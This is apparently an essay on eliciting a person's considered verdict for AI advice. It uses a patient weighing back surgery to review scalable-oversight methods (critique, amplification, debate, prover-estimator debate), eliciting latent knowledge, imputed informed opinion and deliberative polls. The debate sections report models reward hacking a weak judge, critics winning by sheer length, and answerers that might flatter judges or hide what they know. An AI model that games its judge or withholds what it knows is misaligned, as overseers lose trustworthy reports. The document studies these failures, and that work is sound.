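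It is most useful for an answerer to look for answers that don't depend on which way of reflecting is used. Carlsmith notes that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend his resources on eating bricks, whatever else they disagree about. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a similar rule for consumers whose choices are inconsistent. They discard choices people made while their attention or reasoning was impaired, respect preferences that stay the same however the options are presented, and accept that some questions will remain open.

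For answers, let *P* be the set of acceptable procedures. The support for an answer *a* is

*S(a) = (number of procedures in P whose informed asker would advise h to accept a) ÷ (number of procedures in P)*

An answer is settled if S(a) = 1 and ruled out if S(a) = 0. Anything in between is open.

Suppose Ana could reflect by any of ten acceptable procedures. They differ in whom she talks to first, whether she thinks alone, and whether her extra weight on losses counts as a bias. She sees the same records in all ten. After five of them she scores lasting damage at −3, and after the other five she scores it at −1. The operation's expected score is −0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If *d* is her score for damage, the operation breaks even when 0.6 + 0.4*d* = 0, or *d* = −1.5.

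| Answer | Procedures that accept it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "It relieves pain in 60% of people like you and does lasting damage in 40%" | 10 | 1 |
| "It can't do lasting damage" | 0 | 0 |
| "Have the operation" | 5 | 0.5 |
| "Don't have the operation" | 5 | 0.5 |
| "It is worth the risk if lasting damage would be less than 1.5 times as bad for you as relief would be good" | 10 | 1 |

The last answer is settled even though Ana's decision is open, because it tells her what the decision depends on without making it for her.

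The support of 0.5 depends on how the developers count procedures, so it isn't the probability that the operation is worth the risk. If they added five slight variations on a procedure that favours surgery, support for "have the operation" would rise from 5/10 to 10/15, although nobody would have learned anything about Ana. Adding such variations can't change a support of 1 or 0, so those values are more trustworthy. But a single eccentric procedure could change them, so somebody still has to decide which procedures are acceptable. That is easier than choosing the best one, because people who disagree about the best may still agree to exclude hypnotic videos and month-long sleep deprivation.

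Requiring unanimity may also be too strict for warnings. Yudkowsky thought an AI should need much less agreement among extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. If only three of the ten informed Anas would bitterly regret the operation, the answerer should still mention what they would regret.

The answerer should therefore give Ana the success and damage rates without hedging about their acceptability, since every way of reflecting agrees on them. It should explain the break-even point plainly, perhaps by asking whether she would accept a year of numbness in exchange for eighteen months without pain. That question isn't quite the same, but it might help her find her own number. The answerer should also tell her that she could reasonably decide either way after careful thought, and that how she thinks about it may affect her decision. If she asks for a recommendation,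 it should not choose arbitrarily and present the choice as her considered view.

Saying nothing more isn't neutral, however, because Ana has an appointment on Thursday. If waiting is safe, the answerer can point out that she can have surgery later but can't undo it. All ten ways of reflecting might lead her to accept "postpone it while you try physiotherapy", even though they lead to different verdicts on the operation itself. If waiting would make the damage to her back permanent, they no longer all support postponing, and she has to decide by Thursday.

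## Can people be helped to reach a considered verdict?

Ana's ten ways of reflecting are hypothetical, but a developer who wants to train an answerer needs actual verdicts. The direct way to get them is to give real people time, information and help, then ask what they think of an answer. Developers can train on these verdicts or use them to check a trained answerer. Other people can inspect how each verdict came about, which is impossible with an imaginary century of thought. But real people have only days to reflect, so the method works only if that is long enough.

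### How much the judge has to know

Christiano thought people might be helped to reach a considered verdict, because judging one action takes far less reflection than judging a whole future. He wrote on Arbital that a judge guiding an AI's choice needs to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more".

His example of the diamond in one of two boxes shows why. Suppose the AI has read the label on the boxes and weighed them, and that this evidence together makes box A 80% likely. Its choice depends on whose approval it predicts:

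- A judge who has the label and the weights, and at least as long to think, also concludes that A is likelier. She approves of opening A.
- A judge who has looked inside both boxes knows the answer. The AI doesn't know what she saw, but it expects her to approve of A with 80% probability, so it opens A.
- A judge who has read only the label, which points to B, approves of B. An AI that predicts her correctly opens B, against its own evidence.

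Anything the judge knows that the AI doesn't makes no difference to the choice, but the choice can go wrong if the judge lacks knowledge the AI has. (The worst outcome here is an empty box. Where one mistake is much worse than another, as on Christiano's bridge, the judge's ratings also have to reflect the stakes.) So a judge of the advice to Ana needs to understand what the answerer knows about patients like Ana, but she doesn't need to find out whether this particular operation will succeed.

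This makes the reflection modest enough to carry out, with AI systems helping the judge, and developers can then train on the results in the ordinary way. It also limits what the answerer can do. Christiano's Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and his overseer, so his decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. In another post on Arbital, Christiano suggested that the user need only be "within striking distance" of the AI. She could take a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds, and she could use other AI systems or hand the job to people she trusts.

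He conceded that this might not be enough. If developers need real verdicts to train on, each reflection has to be short, perhaps a week. He called it a big open question whether the judge would be well enough informed after a week. Researchers have since proposed several ways to help the judge.

### Criticism from a second AI

The simplest help is a critique. One AI answers the question, a second AI lists what is wrong with the answer, and a person judges the answer. This helps because people can often check a fault they would never have found. Ana might read a report on back surgery several times without noticing that the reported success rate leaves out patients who stopped attending appointments. Once a critic points to the relevant table, she can see the omission for herself.

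Even unstructured help can work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. ("Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.)

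*Confirmation bias* (2025) emphasises, after two studies of human judges, that people are harder to help when they already have the answer of a mostly reliable AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions with two possible answers each. A judge who always agrees with it scores 90. If a critic persuades her to reject five of the ten wrong answers but also six of the right ones, she scores 89, slightly worse than without the critic.

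*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when a critic is worth having. A strong model solved programming problems or grid puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The score averaged the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

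Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. Elasky and his co-authors found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Critics also invent faults, so a critic's remark about missing patients does little to help Ana if she simply believes it.

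### Breaking the question up

A critique still leaves one person to judge the whole answer, but *amplification* divides the work. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI helpers answer those, and she combines their answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and she uses the improved AI as her helper on harder questions. The helper does the job of Christiano's function J, but it starts out weak and improves over many rounds.

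Ana's question might divide into how often the operation works, what physiotherapy could achieve and how much she would mind a numb foot. The first of these divides again into which studies to trust and whether their patients resemble her. If each question splits into three, five levels of splitting produce 3⁵ = 243 questions at the bottom. Each may be easy, and nobody has to understand all of them. But a mistake near the bottom can affect every answer that depends on it, and some questions do not divide usefully. For example, no helper can tell Ana how much she would mind the numb foot, though one can describe what other people found hardest about it.

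Debate uses the same tree of questions, but nobody has to write it all out. Two AIs defend opposing answers, and each attacks the other's weakest point until they reach a claim that a person can check. Beth Barnes, who worked on the method, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to verify the whole tree by following one path down it. In Ana's tree, that means five steps instead of 243 answers.

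### Debate and reflective equilibrium

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) wanted an AI to aim at the answer a person would give if she had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time, and somebody to point out her biases in a way that helped her avoid them. They called this reflective equilibrium, using Rawls's term rather loosely, and presented debate as an attempt to approximate it. The debaters supply the objections she would eventually have thought of.

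In their example, two AIs advise someone on where to go on holiday, and she judges which advice is better. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer, so Bali wins. She never hears about jet lag or the price of flights. But if the first AI is good at choosing objections, it raised its strongest one, so its defeat on the passport is evidence that it would have lost on the others too.

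Debate rewards whichever AI convinces the judge, so it depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Irving and Askell suspected that this holds only for judges above some threshold of ability. Debaters would have a reason to expose a judge's biases if she corrects them once she sees them, but a reason to confirm her prejudices if she enjoys that. Irving and Askell also doubted that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, and expected some disagreements to remain even after people reached it.

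Their own informal trials showed how easily a debate can go wrong. In one, two experts argued about theoretical computer science before a layperson, who picked the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what she was thinking, so the mistake was never corrected. In a later debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript identified the honest side.

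### What happens with human judges

Three larger experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Experiment | Material | Accuracy without and with an adviser | Accuracy without and with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge couldn't read | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
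| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest figures. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read the science-fiction story, but a tool confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. The team also varied how persuasive the AIs were, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. The theory of debate predicts roughly this, since each side gets better at exposing mistakes as it gets better at making a case.

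However, some of the help came from showing judges parts of a text they didn't have. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, and even then judges did better with the whole article. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because experimenters make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its own side, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. They were better at catching a wrong choice when a second AI argued against it.

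The experiments more relevant to Ana involve people who already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Over three rounds, participants questioned either two opposed debaters or one adviser, all with access to scientific references. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The adviser improved the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the mainstream group's by more than seven. Most worryingly, when participants began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they changed their minds about half the time.

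Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The experiments covered topics few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants held a false general belief about their topic, so accuracy in the debate group started below chance. Each participant read a single debate, with three turns of at most 100 words per side. Accuracy in the debate group rose to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement but still a poor score for anyone who plans to train an AI on the verdicts.

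Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from the same judges. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Keeping only verdicts in which judges were at least 85% confident raised it to 75.0%, but discarded almost three-quarters of the verdicts. Discussion among the judges after the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. The team also asked some people about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy was 58.4%, but the margin of error included 50%, so it remains unclear whether a debate corrects a person's wider understanding of the subject or only their view of the claim debated.

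Debate did not reliably help AI judges. With no prior belief imposed on the models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Developers who want to save money by replacing human judges with weaker models can't assume that a method that helps people will also help the models.

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they used a weaker AI as the judge and competition mathematics as the subject. When trained on the judge's verdicts alone, the model peaked at 72.6% accuracy, then got worse as it learned to impress the judge. With a critic training alongside it, the model peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached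 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on verdicts alone and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

This is the best evidence so far that debate can keep a judge's verdicts useful during training. But the critic was also learning to sway the judge, and without a word limit it won almost every debate simply by writing more. Limits of up to 150 words solved this problem but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. A week of careful reflection would presumably include some longer explanations.

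### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A more basic problem arises when the debaters themselves can't find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions, with one side assigned to defend a wrong answer. They report that the dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

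They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes that nobody has published. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors. She picks a number X and asserts that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but her opponent can't tell which, since anyone who always could would be able to find the factors. He can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. She can say the same about his proof that the factors exist, which relies on a complicated mathematical test.

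Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater chooses a step that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, argues that the step supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough steps, she has probably assumed several false things that sound reasonable, and neither she nor her opponent knows which ones.

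Random checks don't help much when one mistake can ruin a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who examines 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, she sees what she would see if the argument were sound. If an argument fails only when 200 of its steps are wrong, 20 checks will find a wrong step about 99% of the time. So a judge can trust a long argument if a few mistakes wouldn't matter, or a short one if she can check all of it. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may break a question into parts that her helpers can't answer correctly.

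Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing each side's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of her two claims 50%. To beat him, Alice would have to know which one deserves more, and she doesn't know that either. If neither side can locate a mistake, Bob wins and the judge rejects the argument.

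Under the protocol, an honest Bob can provably win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can find a *stable* argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion's probability. If an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true and each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each has a probability of 99%, it falls to about 37%. No human judge can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so the protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

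This seems right for Ana. If the case for surgery depends on a hundred steps that could each easily be wrong, "I can't establish that" is a better answer than a confident recommendation. A case based on several large studies that support one another will still hold despite some doubt about each. The drawback is that the answerer may know something true and useful but have no stable argument for it.

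### What the AI knows and the judge doesn't

Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things they couldn't demonstrate step by step to a layperson. A surgeon who has seen thousands of backs may recognise a bad candidate for surgery without being able to say how. Critiques, amplification and debate all work by presenting reasons, but an AI that has learned from a vast number of examples may have none that a person could follow.

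Suppose an answerer trained on 100,000 scans finds a pattern in Ana's scan that raises her chance of relief from 60% to 90% and lowers her chance of lasting damage from 40% to 10%. Ana scores relief at 1 and damage at −3, so the operation's expected score rises from −0.6 to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A judge who sees only the medical records would still advise against surgery. If developers reward the answerer for matching the judge's verdict, it will advise against surgery too, even though its own estimate favors the operation.

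Getting an AI to report such knowledge is the problem that alignment researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. Barnes and Christiano describe the aim as having models "honestly tell us everything they know", so a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should report them. Developers can ask the model and reward accurate reports, but only where they can check the accuracy. When doctors get those cases right, a model that reports what it has learned from the scan gives the same answers as one that reports what a competent doctor would conclude from it, so training rewards both equally. In a case like Ana's their answers differ, and only the first model's answer is any use to her. Where the developers' own labels are mistaken, training even favours the model that reports the doctor's conclusion.

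A track record can partly solve this problem for predictions that eventually come true or fail. The judge doesn't have to follow the AI's reasoning if she can see that, of the last 1,000 patients to whom it gave a 90% chance of relief, about 900 got it. She then knows she can trust its 90% figure, which is enough to judge the advice. A track record helps less when the consequences are decades away, when nobody can observe them, or when the AI has left them out of its report.

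Christiano's argument for limited reflection therefore requires the judge to know as much as the AI, though not more. Learning that much may be impossible within a week, and perhaps for a human given any amount of time.

### From known answers to Ana's −3

All the experiments on debate and criticism described here used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Irving and Askell explained that this was necessary because otherwise nobody could tell whether the method had worked. But people need the method most for questions whose answers nobody knows. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues call the move to such questions the most critical open problem, and suspect that judges will have more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery there. Elasky and colleagues likewise treat the extension of their results beyond code and puzzles as an untested hypothesis.

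A debate could help Ana with the factual half of her question, even if she starts with a mistaken view, because claims about recovery times and nerve damage are much like claims about COVID-19. It could also correct her idea of what living with nerve damage is like, which would affect the score she gives it.

Once Ana's picture is accurate, two AIs might still disagree about her score, with one arguing that lasting damage deserves −3 and the other −1. If there is an independent fact about how bad the damage would be for her, the honest side may have an advantage, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiment. If her considered acceptance is what makes the score right, neither side can appeal to such a fact, and skilled debaters might bring her to either number, depending on who thought of the better comparison. The order of speaking might matter too. Carro and colleagues had their debaters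 write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Researchers can measure that bias on a factual question by comparing verdicts with the right answer. If the order changed Ana's score, they could detect the change but not determine which verdict to keep.

Such comparisons still allow a limited test. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 otherwise identical résumés, some under White-sounding names and some under African American-sounding ones. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to call back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it. Similarly, developers could check whether a debate makes people's verdicts depend less on who spoke first, or on whether they heard "60% relief" or "40% lasting damage". A method that fails this test is a bad guide to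 anyone's values, but a method that passes might still push everybody consistently in the same wrong direction.

Debate also tends to produce a winner, which is unhelpful when careful reflection could go either way. Irving and Askell would allow ties. In preliminary runs on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues found that training with draws did no better than training without a critic, but Ana's problem, unlike those, may not have one right answer. It would be safer to have the AIs debate claims that could settle something and that people who have never met Ana can judge, such as whether most people with a numb foot adapt within a year, or whether Ana's break-even score for damage really is −1.5.

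Paid judges can't supply Ana's −3, though. A judge can follow the surgical evidence as well as she can, but he can learn how much she fears numbness only from her. Verdicts on the evaluative half therefore have to come from the askers themselves. Each asker would need her own week of assisted reflection, but Ana's appointment is on Thursday.

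## Can a considered verdict be predicted without carrying out the reflection?

Instead of giving Ana a week of assisted reflection, we could try to predict what she would conclude. Political scientists have attempted something similar since the 1990s. They can't give a whole electorate briefing papers and time to think, so they estimate how people would vote if they knew more about politics by looking at how similar but better-informed people vote. Computer scientists have since tried to predict slow judgements from quick ones, and to build language-model stand-ins for particular people.

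### Borrowing the opinions of people who know more

*Political Knowledge*, by Ahlstrom-Vij, describes how political scientists in effect impute informed opinions to people who don't have them. Researchers survey people's opinions and personal details and give them a short quiz about politics. They fit a statistical model that predicts opinion from the personal details and the quiz score, then set everyone's score to the maximum and see how the predictions change. "Fully informed" here means only full marks on a quiz, and quizzes with as few as five questions tend to work as well as longer ones.

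With a single personal trait *x*, the model might be

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx + ck + dxk*

Here *p* is the probability that someone holds the opinion, and *k* is 1 for people with full marks and 0 for everyone else. The last term is the interaction between knowledge and the trait. Without it, the predicted effect of knowledge would have the same direction for everyone.

Suppose a hospital surveys patients who are considering Ana's operation and quizzes them about it. Let *x* be 1 for patients in severe pain and 0 for patients in mild pain, and suppose that the best fit is *a* = 0, *b* = 0.4, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1.4. The model then gives these probabilities of wanting surgery:

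| Patient | Less than full marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pain | 50% | 27% |
| Severe pain | 60% | 69% |

Ana is in severe pain and thinks recovery takes a week, so she wouldn't get full marks on a knowledge test. The model predicts a 60% chance that she wants the operation now and a 69% chance that she would want it if she were informed. For someone in mild pain, the same knowledge lowers the predicted chance of wanting surgery.

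Ahlstrom-Vij's example is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The quiz had four true-or-false questions, including whether Parliament has about 100 members. His model has no interaction term, so it is easy to work through by hand. For a white woman aged between 45 and 65, with A-levels and an income in the middle fifth, the coefficients add up to 0.80 − 0.25 − 1.10 + 0.14 = −0.41, or a 40% chance of supporting Remain. Full marks on the quiz add 0.43, which raises her chance to just over 50%. Across the whole sample, support for Remain rises from 52.0% to 56.3%.

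That estimate is sensitive to a small part of the sample. When Ahlstrom-Vij removed the 431 people, out of more than 18,000, whose votes the model predicted worst, informed support for Remain rose to 58.6% and the apparent effect of knowledge grew by half.

Most published effects are of a similar size or smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Scott Althaus found an average gap of 6.5 percentage points between actual and informed opinion across a large set of American survey questions. The gap was often large enough to change which side had the most support. Other researchers estimated average effects of 2.3 points for past elections in Canada and 2.7 points for those in Sweden. An informed electorate would probably have produced a different result in one of the six Canadian elections and two of the six Swedish ones.

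Effects on individuals are larger. Larry Bartels applied the method to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996) and found that the typical voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about ten percentage points away from what it would have been had the voter been informed. Summarising the study later in *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels wrote that the election results were off by only three points on average, because many individual errors cancelled out.

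This cancelling helps predict how an informed country would vote, but it doesn't help Ana. Econlib (2008) raises this problem with extending the method from politics to shopping. Everyone lives under the same government, so only the overall distribution of opinion matters, but people buy things for themselves, and the variation that a statistician labels "error" may be their personal preferences. In the hospital's model, 31% of informed patients in severe pain don't want surgery. Ana could be one of them because of how she feels about numbness, which the model doesn't include.

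### Would she come to agree with them?

The method assumes that people who learn more come to resemble similar people who already know more. This is a weak point because people don't acquire knowledge at random. Patients who already want surgery may read more about it, in which case their enthusiasm explains their knowledge, not the reverse. According to Econlib, this kind of reverse causation is likely to matter much more in markets than in politics, and choosing an operation is closer to buying something than to voting.

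Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured. Ahlstrom-Vij gives extra weight to well-informed people from groups that rarely get full marks, so that the informed and uninformed samples have similar incomes, ages and education. He argues that adjusting for such traits also preserves what people know from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry, because that knowledge tends to go with income and ethnicity. This is reasonable for hunger, but people who follow politics closely may also be more curious or more combative than their neighbours, and researchers can't adjust for those traits if the survey didn't measure them.

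Well-informed people also have faults that nobody would want to pass on to an informed Ana. Bartels notes that partisan misperceptions are often most common among people who know a lot about politics. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%.

Ahlstrom-Vij defends people who believe only their own party with a simulation. Each simulated person meets 100 claims, half of them from her own party, and gains a point for every true claim she believes and loses a point for every false one. If only 30 claims are true, someone who believes everything ends on 30 − 70 = −40, while someone who believes only her own party ends on about −20. Closed-mindedness therefore protects people who are surrounded by falsehoods, but lowers their scores when most claims are true. This may be a good reason to be stubborn during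 an election campaign, but it gives us little reason to treat stubborn people's opinions as a forecast of what Ana would think after hearing both sides.

A better test follows people over time and compares those who learned something with similar people who didn't. Sekhon did this in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, using repeated interviews with the same voters. In the United States, voters whose level of information changed during the campaign differed in their September voting intentions from matched voters whose level didn't change, but the two groups voted alike on election day. In Mexico in 2000, the difference lasted until the vote.

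Sekhon's explanation is that American parties, polls and interest groups give inattentive voters enough cues to vote as better-informed voters do. If so, a gap between informed and uninformed people in one survey may be a poor guide to what learning would change, and the result may depend on the country and month of the survey. But the voters Sekhon studied learned only what people pick up in a campaign, and he doesn't suggest that they voted as perfectly informed people would.

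He also thinks that no data can show who would win if everyone were well informed, because candidates and newspapers would then behave differently. This objection hardly applies to Ana, because the surgeons would behave the same if she alone learned about back surgery.

### Comparing the estimates with people who really learned

A *deliberative poll* asks a random sample of people for their opinions, gives them information and time to consider it, then asks again. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell) describes the first, in which 301 British people spent a weekend in Manchester in April 1994 discussing crime. They received a balanced briefing booklet beforehand, talked in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts and politicians. The poll shows what the same people think once they know more, which the statistical method does not.

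Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points. Although 42% of participants changed their answer on the death penalty, the changes in each direction cancelled out, and average support barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79.

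Some of those changes may mean little, because people often answer the same question differently a few weeks later without having thought about it. The Manchester poll had no randomly assigned control group to show how often this happens. America in One Room, a similar event in Dallas in September 2019, came closer to having one. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares about 500 participants with 844 people who answered the same questions but stayed at home.

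Republican participants' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Their support for continuing to protect people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Opinion in the control group hardly changed. Democrats moved further from the middle on refugees, as their opposition to admitting fewer grew from 58% to 75%.

These shifts are far bigger than the few points imputation usually predicts, but the comparison isn't fair because they come from one party's members on unusually divisive questions, while most imputed effects are averages over whole populations. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, made a fairer comparison by applying both methods to the same respondents. The two sets of estimates were broadly similar. Both indicated that knowledge strongly affects individuals' opinions but usually has a modest effect on aggregate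 opinion, with substantial shifts on a significant minority of issues.

This agreement between the two methods is the best evidence for imputation, because their weaknesses are so different. But estimates that agree about the public can still be wrong about individuals. If 20 of 100 patients switched to favouring surgery and another 20 switched to opposing it, a model that predicted no change would get the total in favour right but be wrong about 40 patients.

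It is also unclear whether knowledge is what changes people's minds at these events. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier polls tested the parts of the event separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Talking to strangers who disagree may cause much of the change, or people may need the discussion before they can use the facts. A model that raises Ana's quiz score predicts what she would think if she knew more. It wasn't designed to predict what she would think after an afternoon with the patient who lost the feeling in her foot, and the two predictions may differ because different ways of reflecting can lead to different verdicts.

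The effects of deliberation may also fade. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the participants' more moderate attitudes as a short-run result, and includes a discussion question for students about why people went back to their old views. But Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found significant differences in voting intentions between the participants and the control group about a year later. A prediction therefore needs to specify a time, because the verdict people give right after deliberating may differ from the one they hold months later.

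### Predicting one person's judgement

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues proposed a way to predict what an individual would conclude after careful thought. A careful judgement may take hours, so thousands of them are hard to collect. The researchers suggested collecting many quick judgements and fewer slow ones, then training a model on both to predict the slow ones. If people who are initially drawn to one kind of argument tend to abandon it later, the model could learn that pattern and apply it to someone who has given only her first reaction.

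Researchers tried to predict people's slow judgements in two tasks. In one, people judged whether politicians' statements were true. In the other, they answered Fermi problems, which call for rough numerical estimates, such as working out which of two unfamiliar quantities is larger. The team collected 25,174 judgements, made at different speeds by more than 800 people, and tested several standard algorithms. They concluded that the data had serious limitations and that finding out whether the idea works would require better tasks. Both tasks also had correct answers, so even a clear success would not have shown whether the method could predict a slow judgement about what matters to someone.

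Language models can use much richer information about a person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. On a long-running American social survey, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The study's headline score of 0.85 is the first figure divided by the second.

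This is impressive as a prediction of what people currently say, but the scoring would be misleading as a test of considered views. It counts changes in a person's answers over the two weeks as unreliability. If Ana spent those weeks reading about surgery and changed her answer for good reasons, the change would lower the standard the simulation has to meet, and the simulation would get no credit for predicting it.

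*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) was a larger test with less encouraging results. It ran 19 studies with people and with language models given detailed information about the same people. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and her simulation's answers averaged only about 0.2. The simulations also varied less than the people did, which is a particular problem for Ana, because a simulation that pulls everybody towards a typical answer will miss whatever is unusual about her. Newer models may do considerably better, but this study, like Park's, compared simulations with the answers people gave, not with the answers they would have given after careful thought.

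A suitable test would combine these methods with a deliberative poll. Researchers would interview people before the weekend of deliberation, have the model predict the answers they would give afterwards, and check its accuracy separately for those who changed their minds. Overall accuracy would not be enough, because on the death penalty in Manchester, a model that repeated each person's first answer would have been right 58% of the time but wrong about everyone whose view had changed. The control group would also matter, since it shows how many people change their answers for no particular reason.

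### The missing label

Passing this test would show only that a model can predict what people think after a weekend. In machine learning, a *label* is the correct output attached to a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Predicting a fully informed verdict would require examples labelled with fully informed verdicts, and nobody has ever observed one. *Attitudes to biotechnology*, which uses the political scientists' method, acknowledges this limit. It estimates what opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the currently best-informed members of the public, but its data cannot show what people would think if they knew more than anyone does now.

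Predicting a considered verdict from earlier opinions requires extrapolation, and different assumptions can fit the same evidence. Suppose the hospital finds that 70% of patients like Ana want surgery at first, 60% after a week's reflection and 55% after two weeks. In one model, the weekly change halves each time, so the share approaches 50%. In another, the weekly change rises by 5 points each time, from −10 to −5, then 0, then +5, so the share eventually returns to 70%.

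| Weeks of reflection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions settle | 70% | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Opinions return | 70% | 60% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 70% |

Both models fit the first three figures perfectly, but their predictions for week five differ by almost 20 points. The first seems more natural, although people sometimes return to their old views. Following the patients for five weeks would decide between these two, but other models would fit all six figures and still give different predictions for the sixth week.

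Developers can test how well a model predicts the verdicts people would reach after longer reflection. They could train it on verdicts reached after a minute or an hour, then compare its predictions for a week of reflection with the verdicts of people who spent the week reflecting. Repeated success would be a reason to trust the model to predict verdicts reached after two weeks, provided that the second week involved the same kind of thinking. It would be a much weaker reason to trust predictions about a century of reflection, in which people would meet arguments that don't appear in the model's data and might come to care about different things.

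On factual questions, developers can also check a prediction against the hospital's records, but they have no such records for Ana's −3.

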